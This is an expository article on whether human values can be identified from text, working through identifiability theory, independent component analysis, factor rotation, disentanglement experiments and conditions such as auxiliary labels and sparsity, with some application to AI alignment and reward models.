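# Are human values identifiable from the text people produce?

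## What would it mean for values to be identifiable from text?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when the full distribution of the observable data fixes its value uniquely. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949 to distinguish uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample from uncertainty that would remain even with an infinite one. Human values can't be observed directly, and people's letters, reviews and arguments reflect not only what they care about but also what they believe, whom they are writing to and what happened to them that week. Asking whether values are identifiable from text means asking whether all the text people could ever produce would be enough to work out their values, or whether several different sets of values would fit it equally well.

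The question has practical importance in artificial intelligence because developers train language models on people's writing and then adjust them using people's judgements of texts, hoping that the models will respect human values. A value here is whatever a person treats as worth having, doing or being.

### How values get into text

Suppose that each writer carries a list of numbers $v$, one for each thing the writer might care about, with larger numbers for greater care. Let $b$ stand for the writer's beliefs about the world and $c$ for the circumstances of writing: the topic, the audience, the genre, the occasion. Some process turns all three into words,

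$$x = g(v, b, c),$$

where $x$ is the text and $g$, the mixing function, covers everything that happens between caring about something and typing a sentence. An observer sees only $x$. The values, beliefs and circumstances are latent variables, quantities that help to generate the data without appearing in them, and the observer does not know $g$ either.

The set-up comes from nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA), a branch of statistics that tries to recover independent hidden signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) presents it in almost the same form. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text. There, the observation is a prompt together with a response, and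 some of the hidden variables behind it matter to people's real preferences, while others, such as length, only correlate with them.

This picture requires that there be a $v$ to find. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, point out that we can speak of recovering the true hidden factors only if those factors exist and the model contains the process that produced the data. If what a person cares about changes completely depending on who they are with, a theorem about a single stable $v$ does not apply to that person.

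Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model has unknown parameters $\theta$, and each setting of them implies a probability $P_\theta(x)$ for every possible observation. The model is identifiable if

$$P_{\theta_1}(x) = P_{\theta_2}(x) \ \text{ for every } x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \theta_1 = \theta_2 .$$

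Two different settings of $\theta$ are observationally equivalent if they give every possible text the same probability, and one such pair makes the model unidentifiable. For text, $\theta$ comprises the mixing function $g$ and the distribution of $v$, $b$ and $c$ across writers and occasions. Recovering a particular writer's values takes a further step. If $g$ is invertible and adds no noise, anyone who knows it can invert it to recover the values from the text. If $g$ adds noise, they can recover at most a probability distribution over the values that might lie behind the text.

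Few interesting models meet the strict definition, so theorists relax it by specifying in advance an ambiguity they will accept. Under the relaxed definition, values are identifiable from text if any two explanations that imply the same distribution of text also attribute the same values to the writers, up to the accepted ambiguity. The residual ambiguity consists of the changes to the latent variables that no amount of the same kind of data can rule out.

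### Care times occasion

A toy case has most of the problem in it. Say that the share of a person's texts that condemn lying equals how much the person cares about honesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by how often an occasion to condemn a lie arises. One writer cares a lot (0.8) and seldom meets a lie (0.1). Another cares half as much (0.4) and meets lies twice as often (0.2). Then

$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08,$$

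and both condemn lying in 8 texts out of 100. From 10,000 texts by each, an observer could estimate that rate to within about half a percentage point, and from a million texts to within about a twentieth of a point. The two writers would still look exactly alike, and so would anyone else whose two numbers multiply to 0.08. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the same trouble with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports heads if the number is positive. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so infinitely many pairs fit any record of tosses.

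The texts still reveal some facts about the writers. Neither writer's level of care can be below 0.08, because occasions cannot arise more than 100% of the time. And if two people meet lies equally often, and one condemns them in 8% of texts and the other in 4%, the first cares exactly twice as much, however often they meet lies. Basse and Bojinov designed their definition partly to allow for such cases, where one feature of the unknowns is identifiable even though the unknowns as a whole are not.

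If two descriptions fit every text equally well, the difference between them doesn't matter while the writers' circumstances stay the same, but it can matter when they change. Suppose one writer deals with a lie in 10% of texts and condemns it 80% of the time, while another deals with one in 20% of texts and condemns it 40% of the time. Both condemn lying in 8% of their texts, and if the occasions double for both, each rate rises to 16%. But if both take a job in which every text deals with a lie, the first will condemn lying in 80% of texts and the second in 40%. Counting how often each writer meets a lie would have told them apart beforehand, but that count is a different kind of data, which more text of the old kind does not supply.

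### More text, or more kinds of text

Estimation is the problem of how much data it takes, and what method, to get close to an answer already known to be unique. Identifiability, which is whether the answer is unique, is a property of the model, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, so a better algorithm can't make up for its absence. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, makes the distinction in terms of samples. Statistical theory deals with what one can infer about a population from a sample, while the study of identification deals with the difficulties that remain "when sample size grows without bound". He adds that the difficulties of identification are often the dominant ones.

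Still, a failure of exact identifiability can be nearly harmless. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies models of the kind that psychologists fit to questionnaires. A person answers $p$ yes/no items, and hidden traits or attitudes set the probability of each yes through a curve of known shape. With few assumptions about how the traits are distributed in the population, exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the parameters, because a change in the assumed distribution can offset any small change in the items. But as the number of items grows, the gap between parameter settings that fit equally well shrinks at least as fast as $\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$ for some positive constant $c$, which is faster than any negative power of $p$.

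This result may not carry over to text. Cui and Xu's theorem relies on a growing number of different questions that bear on the same few traits, and more respondents alone would not be enough. In the lying example, extra texts correspond to extra respondents. Adding a new topic such as cruelty doesn't make the estimates more precise either, because it adds its own unknown degree of care and its own unknown rate of occasions. The theorem also requires the known response curve and answers that are independent of one another given the traits, and neither condition obviously holds for prose.

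### Grades of success

If a writer gives honesty a weight of 0.8 and loyalty a weight of 0.3, the best outcome is that the text distribution determines both weights and which value each belongs to. This outcome is rare, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy call it strong identifiability.

The next kind of identifiability is recovery up to reordering and rescaling. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines this as recovery in which each recovered variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable. The observer gets one score per value, without labels or units. Our writer might score 3 and 16, with no indication of which number is honesty. But each score depends on only one value, so an observer who works out which score is honesty, and whether higher means more or less honest, can rank people on it.

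If the weights are recovered only up to a linear map, that separation is lost. The observer might get the sum and the difference of the two weights, 1.1 and 0.5, and a high sum could mean an honest writer or a loyal one. Rotation of the hidden factors is the classic case. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) extends this slightly to a linear map plus a shift, and distinguishes three things an observer might recover up to that map: only the distribution of the hidden variables across the population, the mixing function as well, or the hidden variables behind each observation. The last requires that no two hidden states produce the same observation. An observer could therefore learn how values are distributed across a society without being able to identify any particular person's values.

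Ng and colleagues aim for less than recovering each variable separately. They call a group of variables subspace identifiable if an observer can recover it up to an invertible transformation within the group. For our writer, that means a code containing everything about honesty and loyalty and nothing about beliefs or circumstances, though the two values may be mixed nonlinearly. Li and colleagues describe this kind of block recovery as weaker than component-wise recovery but often more realistic. It is usually ranked below linear identifiability too, but that ranking is open to doubt when values are the target. A linear map over all the latent variables could blend honesty with a belief about how common lying is, which is arguably worse than mixing values only with each other.

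The last case is partial identification, where the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of possible values. In the lying example, the set for care runs from 0.08 to 1, which is nearly useless. If a writer condemned lying in 70% of texts, care would have to be at least 0.7, which is a useful bound. Manski argues that bounds like these are the honest result of weak assumptions, and that researchers who insist on a single number often rely on assumptions they cannot defend.

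### What the word "values" could denote

So far $v$ has been a list of weights. For example, the 2025 paper *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* sets the reward of a response to $\tfrac{1}{4}z_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are hidden features of the text and the weights are ¼ and ¾. The reward function is the score these weights produce, and a preference is the ranking of one response above another based on that score.

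These are different targets, and information is lost at each step. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves every ranking unchanged. If all the available responses have the same $z_1$, the weight on $z_1$ doesn't affect any ranking. Recovering preferences is therefore easier than recovering weights, but it is also less informative, because rankings of familiar options may not determine how a person would rank new ones.

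Psychologists tend to work with named dimensions. The best-known scheme, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. As Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) summarize the theory in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, values are beliefs closely linked to emotion that inform the choice of actions. In this account, the set is the same across cultures and tends to stay fixed in an adult, and when two values conflict, the person follows the one they rank as more important. The list translates easily into a ten-entry vector, but only the top grade of identifiability would deliver "security" and "benevolence" as separate, labelled quantities. Smart and colleagues note that ethnographic work challenges the theory, finding that values depend more on particular situations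 than a fixed list allows.

The same paper reports what researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, mean by "values". Smart and colleagues started from four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two team members read each paper with a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, while principles did so in only 9%. About 91% did not specify which group of people's values were at issue.

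The sample was bound to lean towards preferences, because it was drawn from papers that cite four starting papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The readers agreed about 85% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value. Corrected for chance, agreement on that question was just 0.22, where 1 is perfect. It seems safe to conclude that preferences are the field's default, but not to rely on the exact share of papers that leave values undefined.

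Identifiability also depends on whose values are in question. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If the groups swapped preferences, the overall share choosing A would still be one half. An observer who had only the pooled answers could not tell which group held which view, and the same is true of an observer who had only unsigned text.

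### Plain text and compared text

In a plain corpus, an observer tries to infer the writers' values from what they chose to write. In compared text, a judge reads two passages, often machine-written responses to the same prompt, and says which is better. This judgement is evidence about the judge, so if she picks the longer of two essays, her choice may reflect her taste, or that she was in a hurry, but it reveals nothing about the writers' values. The usual statistical model gives each response a hidden reward and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the two rewards. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, only reward differences are therefore identifiable from such data.

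## Why can hidden factors not be recovered from data alone?

The easiest version of the problem is the one where hidden factors simply add up. Suppose that an observer scores each person's texts on several features, such as how strongly they condemn broken promises, and that each score is a weighted sum of the person's hidden factors. Then

$$x = Av,$$

where $v$ lists the hidden factors, $x$ lists the scores, and the square, invertible matrix $A$ holds the weights. The observer knows neither $A$ nor $v$, but assumes that the factors are statistically independent, so that knowing one of them reveals nothing about the others. This is linear independent component analysis (linear ICA), which Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, framed as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible.

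In linear ICA, if at most one factor has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the distribution of $x$ determines $A$ up to the order and scale of the factors. Order and scale remain undetermined because listing the factors in a different order, or doubling one of them and halving its weights, doesn't change any score. Comon's paper made the result well known, although Darmois and Skitovich had proved it in the 1950s, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, add that the condition on Gaussian factors applies only when the factors do not outnumber the scores.

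### Why bell curves are the bad case

With ten factors and ten scores, $A$ has 100 unknown entries. The variances and covariances of the scores supply 55 equations, leaving 45 unknowns, which are the angles of a rotation in ten-dimensional space. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) describes this stage as solving half the problem. The other half has to come from the shape of the distribution, which correlations do not capture.

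The shape of the data's distribution helps identify hidden factors because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the variables themselves. One measure of shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and 6 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. An equal blend of two independent Laplace factors has a kurtosis of 4.5. Across different directions through the data, kurtosis therefore peaks at 6 exactly where a direction picks out a single factor.

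If the factors are Gaussian, every blend of them is exactly Gaussian too, and there are no peaks to find. Let $v_1$ be honesty and $v_2$ loyalty, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(v_1, v_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{v_1^2+v_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre, so it looks the same from every angle. The blends $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v_1-v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A person at (2, 0), very honest and of average loyalty, can equally be read as a person at (1.41, 1.41), well above average on both. The weights absorb the change. For any rotation $R$,

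$$x = Av = (AR^{T})(Rv),$$

so the rotated factors with the counter-rotated weights give exactly the same scores. More people would not help, because the two readings agree about everyone's scores.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja explain that when only some of the factors are Gaussian, the observer can still recover each non-Gaussian factor, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed with each other. The condition allows one Gaussian factor because it has no other Gaussian factor to mix with.

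*DSReg* (2026), a paper on representations learned by neural networks, concludes that no criterion based only on the distribution of Gaussian factors can detect a rotation of them. Detecting one requires observing something else that changes when the factors rotate.

### Rotation in questionnaires about values

Psychologists often use factor analysis to reduce a long questionnaire to a few hidden dimensions, modeling the answers as weighted sums of factors plus noise. Because of the rotation problem, different sets of factors can fit the same answers equally well. For a questionnaire about values, one analyst might report a factor for honesty and a factor for loyalty, while another might report a factor for general moral strictness and a factor for putting honesty before loyalty.

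*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) recounts the old dispute over whether rotated factors mean anything. In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves as many entries as possible at zero, and statisticians objected. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin showed that with Gaussian factors all rotations fit equally well. Two years later, Kaiser introduced varimax, which became the standard method. It picks the rotation with the greatest variance in the squared entries of each factor, which tends to push entries towards either zero or large values. Textbooks continued to report both Anderson and Rubin's objection and the observation that rotated factors are easier to interpret, without explaining how both could be right.

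Rohe and Zeng explain that the objection assumes Gaussian factors. By a theorem dating back to James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same from every angle. Any other shape contains some information about the true axes. They prove that varimax finds those axes, up to order and sign, if the people are independent draws from one population, the factors are independent of one another, and every factor has a kurtosis above 3. They also set each variance to 1, which is only a choice of units. Thurstone's preference for zeros is consistent with the kurtosis condition, since any factor that is zero for more than five people in six, though not for everyone, must have a kurtosis above 3. For example, a factor that is absent in 90% of people and equally likely to be +1 or −1 in the rest has a kurtosis of 10.

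Thurstone also proposed a visual test, in which people are plotted on two factors at a time. If the points form streaks running out from the centre, the axes belong along the streaks. If they form a round cloud, he wrote, the plot "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng applied this test to text, using a table of which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the eight components they kept showed clear streaks, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes. Text can therefore be far enough from Gaussian for the rotation to be detectable, but these factors describe which words occur together and could as easily be topics as values.

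The argument from zeros probably fails for a value like security, because it is hard to believe that five people in six place no weight on it at all. For varimax to recover it, its kurtosis would have to be high for some other reason. Suppose instead that honesty and loyalty are each spread evenly over a range, which gives each a kurtosis of 1.8. The distribution is not Gaussian and the true axes are identifiable, but varimax would miss them. Because it favours high kurtosis, it would choose the sum and the difference of the two values, which are as far from the true axes as a rotation can get. Methods that look for any departure from a kurtosis of 3, in either direction, would find the true axes. Values may also not be independent, since people who prize tradition may well tend to prize conformity too.

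### When the mixing can be curved

Nobody has shown that prose is a weighted sum of hidden factors, so the more relevant case is $x = f(v)$, where $f$ can be any smooth, invertible function. In this case, knowing that the factors are non-Gaussian no longer helps us recover them. Darmois showed why in 1952 with a construction that needs only two scores, $x_1$ and $x_2$.

First, replace each person's $x_1$ by the share of people who score lower on it:

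$$z_1 = F(x_1).$$

Next, take only the people with exactly the same $x_1$, and find the share of them who score lower on $x_2$:

$$z_2 = F(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

This second step spreads people who share the same value of $x_1$ evenly between 0 and 1, whatever that value is. Knowing $z_1$ therefore doesn't help predict $z_2$, so the two are independent. The steps can also be reversed, going from $z_1$ to $x_1$ and then from $z_2$ to $x_2$. So $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent hidden factors that generate exactly the observed scores, and we can construct them without using the true mixing function.

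Suppose honesty $v_1$ and loyalty $v_2$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Condemning broken promises reflects both, so $x_1 = v_1 + v_2$, while praise for standing by friends reflects only loyalty, so $x_2 = v_2$. A person with honesty 0.6 and loyalty 0.2 then scores 0.8 and 0.2 on these features. Of all people, 32% score below 0.8 on the first feature. Among those who score exactly 0.8, loyalty is spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so 25% have loyalty below 0.2. The construction therefore assigns this person the values (0.32, 0.25). Someone with honesty 0.2 and loyalty 0.6 is assigned (0.32, 0.75). Both people get the same score on the first supposed value, although one cares three times as much about honesty as the other.

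Running the construction in the opposite order, starting from $x_2$, gives 0.2 and then 0.6, which are the person's true loyalty and true honesty. Both readings fit the scores perfectly, and both consist of independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. An observer who knew that the mixing was linear could reject the first reading, because it reproduces the scores only with a curved mixing function. Without that knowledge, the observer would have no reason in the data to prefer the second.

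A more specific assumption about how the factors are distributed would not solve the problem either. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that one can stretch the evenly spread $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately to have any distributions, including exactly those of the true factors, without coming any closer to the factors themselves. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, because any observed variable could count as one of the hidden factors if independence were the only requirement. In the example, $z_1$ is just the condemnation of broken promises on a percentile scale, so it measures a habit of writing rather than a value.

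Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing functions, and showed how to construct families of them. Their method extends Darmois's to any number of variables by building each new factor from the distribution of the next score given all the factors built so far. Applying a different linear transformation to the scores before starting generally gives a different set of factors. However, they also found that the solution is unique up to a rotation when there are two factors, the mixing function preserves angles, and some further assumptions hold.

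Without such restrictions on the mixing function, far more than a rotation is left undetermined. Hälvä and colleagues say the possible solutions have no trivial relation to one another, so relabelling the factors or changing their units is not enough to turn one solution into another. For text, the hidden factors include beliefs and circumstances as well as values. A supposed value could therefore be a nonlinear blend of how much a writer cares about honesty and how often the writer encounters lies, and it would still pass every test of fit and independence.

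Close to any point, a smooth mixing function is nearly linear and can be described by a matrix of weights. If the mixing is linear everywhere, that matrix is the same at every point, and Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja describe how comparing two points can be enough to determine it. If the mixing is curved, the extra freedom comes from the matrix changing from point to point. With ten factors, each point adds its own 45 undetermined angles.

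### An experiment with 12,000 models

In the 2010s many machine-learning researchers hoped that neural networks would find the hidden factors anyway. They called a representation disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one coordinate of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested that hope with a theorem and a very large experiment in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

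The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a joint density. Infinitely many transformations scramble such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the joint distribution stays the same. Suppose a method finds a representation that perfectly separates the original factors. The scrambled factors explain the data equally well, but the same representation mixes all of them together. A method that uses only the data therefore has no basis for choosing which set of factors to separate.

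Locatello and colleagues tested six variants of the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The variants differ mostly in how they push those numbers towards independence. The team trained each variant at six strengths of that pressure, from 50 random starting points, on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known. They scored the results with six measures of disentanglement.

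On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The lucky runs were hard to identify without the true factors, because quantities that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt the images, showed no clear relation to the scores. The team also tried choosing settings on data where the true factors were known and reusing them elsewhere. On the same images and the same measure, a new run with the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model 80.7% of the time. That fell to 54.9%, barely above chance, when both the images and the measure were drawn at random.

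We would expect this dependence on starting points if many explanations fit equally well, but imperfect training could also produce it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Models of this type also commonly assume Gaussian factors, which, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, brings back the old rotation problem in addition to the nonlinear one. The data were small artificial images, so we can learn little about text from the percentages. The theorem applies to text more readily because it doesn't depend on anything specific to images.

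### What further assumptions can add

Darmois's construction and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues rule out recovery from fit and independence alone, but not recovery under further assumptions about the factors or the mixing. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem does not account for whatever structure real processes have, and that some method might find the right explanation in practice. Darmois's construction also treats the observations as independent draws from one distribution, so dates, authors and other side information could still help.

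Even without side information, hidden factors can now provably be recovered for particular kinds of curved mixing. Wu assumes that the factors form several bell-shaped clusters and that the mixing function is linear within each of a finite number of regions. The clusters help because two unequal ones are typically enough to break the symmetry of a single round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. If the boundaries between regions also leave distinct traces in the data, and no two combinations of cluster and region look identical, the factors' distribution and the mixing function are identifiable up to a linear map and a shift. Further conditions, including independence within each cluster, reduce the ambiguity to order, scale and shift. Writers may well fall into clusters without anyone labelling them, but it is much less clear that the mapping from what they care about to what they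 write is piecewise linear.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes instead that small changes in different factors move the observation in directions at right angles to one another. Under that assumption, the factors can be recovered on the same condition as in linear ICA, which is that they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The paper presents this as a direct challenge to the impossibility result. That seems too strong, because the impossibility result is about mixing functions without this restriction. The assumption is also easy to violate. In the example of the broken promises, a little more honesty raises only the first score, while a little more loyalty raises both equally, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart.

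## What side information would make the factors recoverable?

Most texts carry labels, such as a letter's author and date or a forum post's community. The main positive results in nonlinear ICA come from using such labels. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the dominant device for restoring identifiability as an auxiliary variable, which is an observed label that shifts the distribution of the hidden factors.

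The broken promises example shows how a label helps. Honesty $v_1$ and loyalty $v_2$ gave the scores $x_1 = v_1 + v_2$ and $x_2 = v_2$, and Darmois's construction fitted these scores with two false but independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Suppose a second community writes in the same way, but all its members have honesty of at least 0.5. Among members with $x_1 = 0.8$, loyalty can't exceed 0.3, so $z_2$, which is loyalty divided by 0.8, can't exceed 0.375. Among those with $x_1 = 1$, loyalty can reach 0.5, and so can $z_2$. The range of $z_2$ therefore depends on $z_1$, so the false factors are not independent in this community. True honesty and loyalty are independent in both communities, so the observer can reject the false explanation.

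This works because honesty shifts separately from loyalty in the second community, while the mixing function stays the same. Two communities are enough to rule out this false explanation, but ruling out all of them takes more.

### Telling true labels from shuffled ones

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, worked out how many contexts are enough. They assume that $x = f(v)$, where $v$ lists all $n$ hidden factors and $f$ is smooth, invertible and the same for every label $u$. Within each context, the factors must be independent:

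$$\log p(v \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(v_i, u).$$

Their method, contrastive learning, turns the search for hidden factors into a classification task. One set of data pairs each text with its true label. The other pairs each text with a label drawn at random from the same corpus. A neural network learns to tell the two sets apart, using a score of the form

$$r(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i\big(h_i(x), u\big).$$

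The network computes each number $h_i(x)$ from the text alone, and $\psi_i$ converts that number and the label into evidence that the pair is genuine. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible score is $r = \log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$. If a text is four times as likely in one community as in the whole corpus, then $r = \log 4$, and the network gives an 80% probability that the pair is genuine.

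The unknown function $f$ stretches some regions of the factor space and squeezes others, but it does so equally in $p(x \mid u)$ and $p(x)$, so this effect cancels. That leaves

$$\sum_i \psi_i\big(h_i(x), u\big) = \sum_i q_i(v_i, u) - \log p(v).$$

Each term on the left contains only one learned number, so differentiating with respect to two different learned numbers makes the left side zero. The right side keeps terms for every true factor that depends on both numbers. Each context gives another set of equations in those terms, and with enough different contexts the only solution is for each true factor to depend on at most one learned number.

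What counts as "enough different contexts" is the theorem's variability condition. For each context, take the slope and the curvature of every factor's log density at a point $v$, and stack them into a list of $2n$ numbers:

$$w(v,u) = \left(\frac{\partial q_1}{\partial v_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial q_n}{\partial v_n}, \frac{\partial^2 q_1}{\partial v_1^2}, \dots, \frac{\partial^2 q_n}{\partial v_n^2}\right).$$

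Every point must have $2n+1$ contexts for which the $2n$ differences between the first context's list and those of the others are linearly independent. The learned numbers then match the true factors up to order and an invertible rescaling of each one. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard most of their other assumptions as weak or natural, but not this one.

### Twenty-one contexts for ten values

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a related result for a variational autoencoder in which the assumed distribution of the hidden factors depends on the label. They call it the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE. It allows noise and more observed features than factors, but it assumes that each factor's distribution has a particular form:

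$$p(v_i \mid u) \propto Q_i(v_i)\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(v_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\right).$$

Here the label controls $k$ numbers $\lambda_{ij}$ for each factor. If the factor follows a bell curve and the label changes both its mean and its variance, then $k = 2$, with $T_{i1} = v_i$ and $T_{i2} = v_i^2$. The condition requires $nk+1$ contexts whose $nk$ differences in $\lambda$ are linearly independent.

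For ten values with shifting means and variances, $nk + 1 = 10 \times 2 + 1 = 21$. The condition of Hyvärinen and colleagues also gives $2 \times 10 + 1 = 21$. The two conditions are equivalent for bell curves, because the slopes and curvatures at any point determine the $\lambda$s and vice versa. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that this family is too simple for their theorem, but that seems too strict, since this family meets their variability condition whenever it meets that of Khemakhem and colleagues.

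Twenty-one is a minimum, and it applies only if the ten values are the only hidden factors. The text must determine all the factors, so they must include any beliefs and circumstances that also shape the text. Adding 40 of those, each with a shifting mean and variance, raises the minimum to 101.

Under the basic iVAE theorem, the functions $T_{ij}(v_i)$ are recoverable only up to an invertible linear map, which could still blend honesty with loyalty. When each factor has at least two such functions ($k \ge 2$), mild smoothness conditions rule out this blending. If the observer also knows that the factors are normally distributed, only the unit and zero point of each value remain undetermined.

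But if the factors follow bell curves and only their means shift, the blending remains. Each community forms a round cloud of people, and moving a round cloud doesn't reveal its axes. If honesty has a variance of 4 in one community and loyalty a variance of 1, that community's cloud is an ellipse. The rotated factors $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v_1-v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ have a correlation of 0.6 in that community, so the observer can reject them. Communities therefore have to differ in how much their members' values vary, as well as in their average values.

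Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with five factors and 40 contexts of 1,000 observations each. The recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three autoencoders that ignored the labels failed to recover them. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee also requires training with an infinitely flexible model, infinite data, an approximation that can match the exact answer and an optimizer that finds the global maximum.

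### When all contexts differ along one line

Having 21 communities is not enough if they all differ in the same way. Suppose an observer collects texts from communities spread from left to right in politics. Every value has a variance of 1 everywhere, and the list of ten means moves in proportion to a community's position $t$:

$$m(t) = m(0) + t\,a.$$

Every community then differs from the one at $t = 0$ by a multiple of the same list $a$. The condition requires 20 independent differences, but this corpus has only one, and adding more communities on the same line would not change that.

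The labels still reveal the weighted sum $a \cdot v$ of a writer's values, because moving from one community to another changes the log probability of those values by an amount that depends only on this sum. For example, say each step to the right raises tradition by 1, lowers universalism by 1 and leaves the other values alone. Tradition exceeds universalism by 1 both for a writer with tradition 0.5 and universalism −0.5 and for a writer with tradition 1.5 and universalism 0.5, so moving between communities multiplies the probability of both writers' texts by the same factor. The observer can therefore learn how far to the right each writer's values lie, but the labels don't help to separate tradition from universalism.

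A single scale can work if the factors' parameters follow a curve, not a straight line, as the scale changes. In an example from Khemakhem and colleagues, two factors have variances $u$ and $u^2$. At $u = 1, 2, 3$ the variances are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which do not lie on a line. Political extremes might also differ from the centre in ways that the two ends share. But for ten values the curve would have to bend through all 20 dimensions, and if it bent only slightly, detecting the bend would presumably take an enormous amount of text. Khemakhem and colleagues also show that contexts whose parameters shift randomly and independently satisfy the condition almost surely, but real communities have shared histories, so there is little reason to expect their values to shift that way.

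### Doing without labels

In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) avoid the need for labels by restricting which factors influence which observed features. Their condition, structural sparsity, requires each factor to be the only one that some set of features has in common. Suppose one feature of a text reflects honesty and loyalty, another honesty and security, and a third loyalty and security. The first two share only honesty, the first and third only loyalty, and the last two only security.

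The observer then chooses the explanation with the fewest connections among those that fit the data. If the condition holds, along with some technical conditions that rule out coincidences, this recovers independent factors up to order and an invertible rescaling of each. This works because a blend of the true factors would need more connections to produce the same features.

The broken-promises example does not meet this condition, because honesty appears only in $x_1$, where loyalty also appears. The true explanation connects honesty to $x_1$, and loyalty to both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Darmois's false explanation connects $z_1$ to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $z_2$ to $x_2$. Both explanations have three connections, so preferring the one with fewer doesn't distinguish them.

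For text, the worst obstacle is a factor that influences everything. Formality, for instance, probably affects nearly every choice of words. If it affects every feature, then every set of features has formality in common, and no value can meet the sparsity condition. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) offers a partial solution. It proves that factors which shift with a label can be recovered as a group (subspace identifiable), even if they depend on one another, given one more context than there are shifting factors. Sparsity is then needed only to separate the factors that don't shift. With texts labelled by genre, an observer might remove formality and audience as a group and use sparsity to separate the values, provided that genre doesn't shift the values too.

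Zheng and Zhang also extend the sparsity result to data with more features than factors, where the condition is easier to meet because there are more sets of features to choose from. This suits text, which has many features. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) relies on a related condition, that each factor influences the observations in a sufficiently distinct way.

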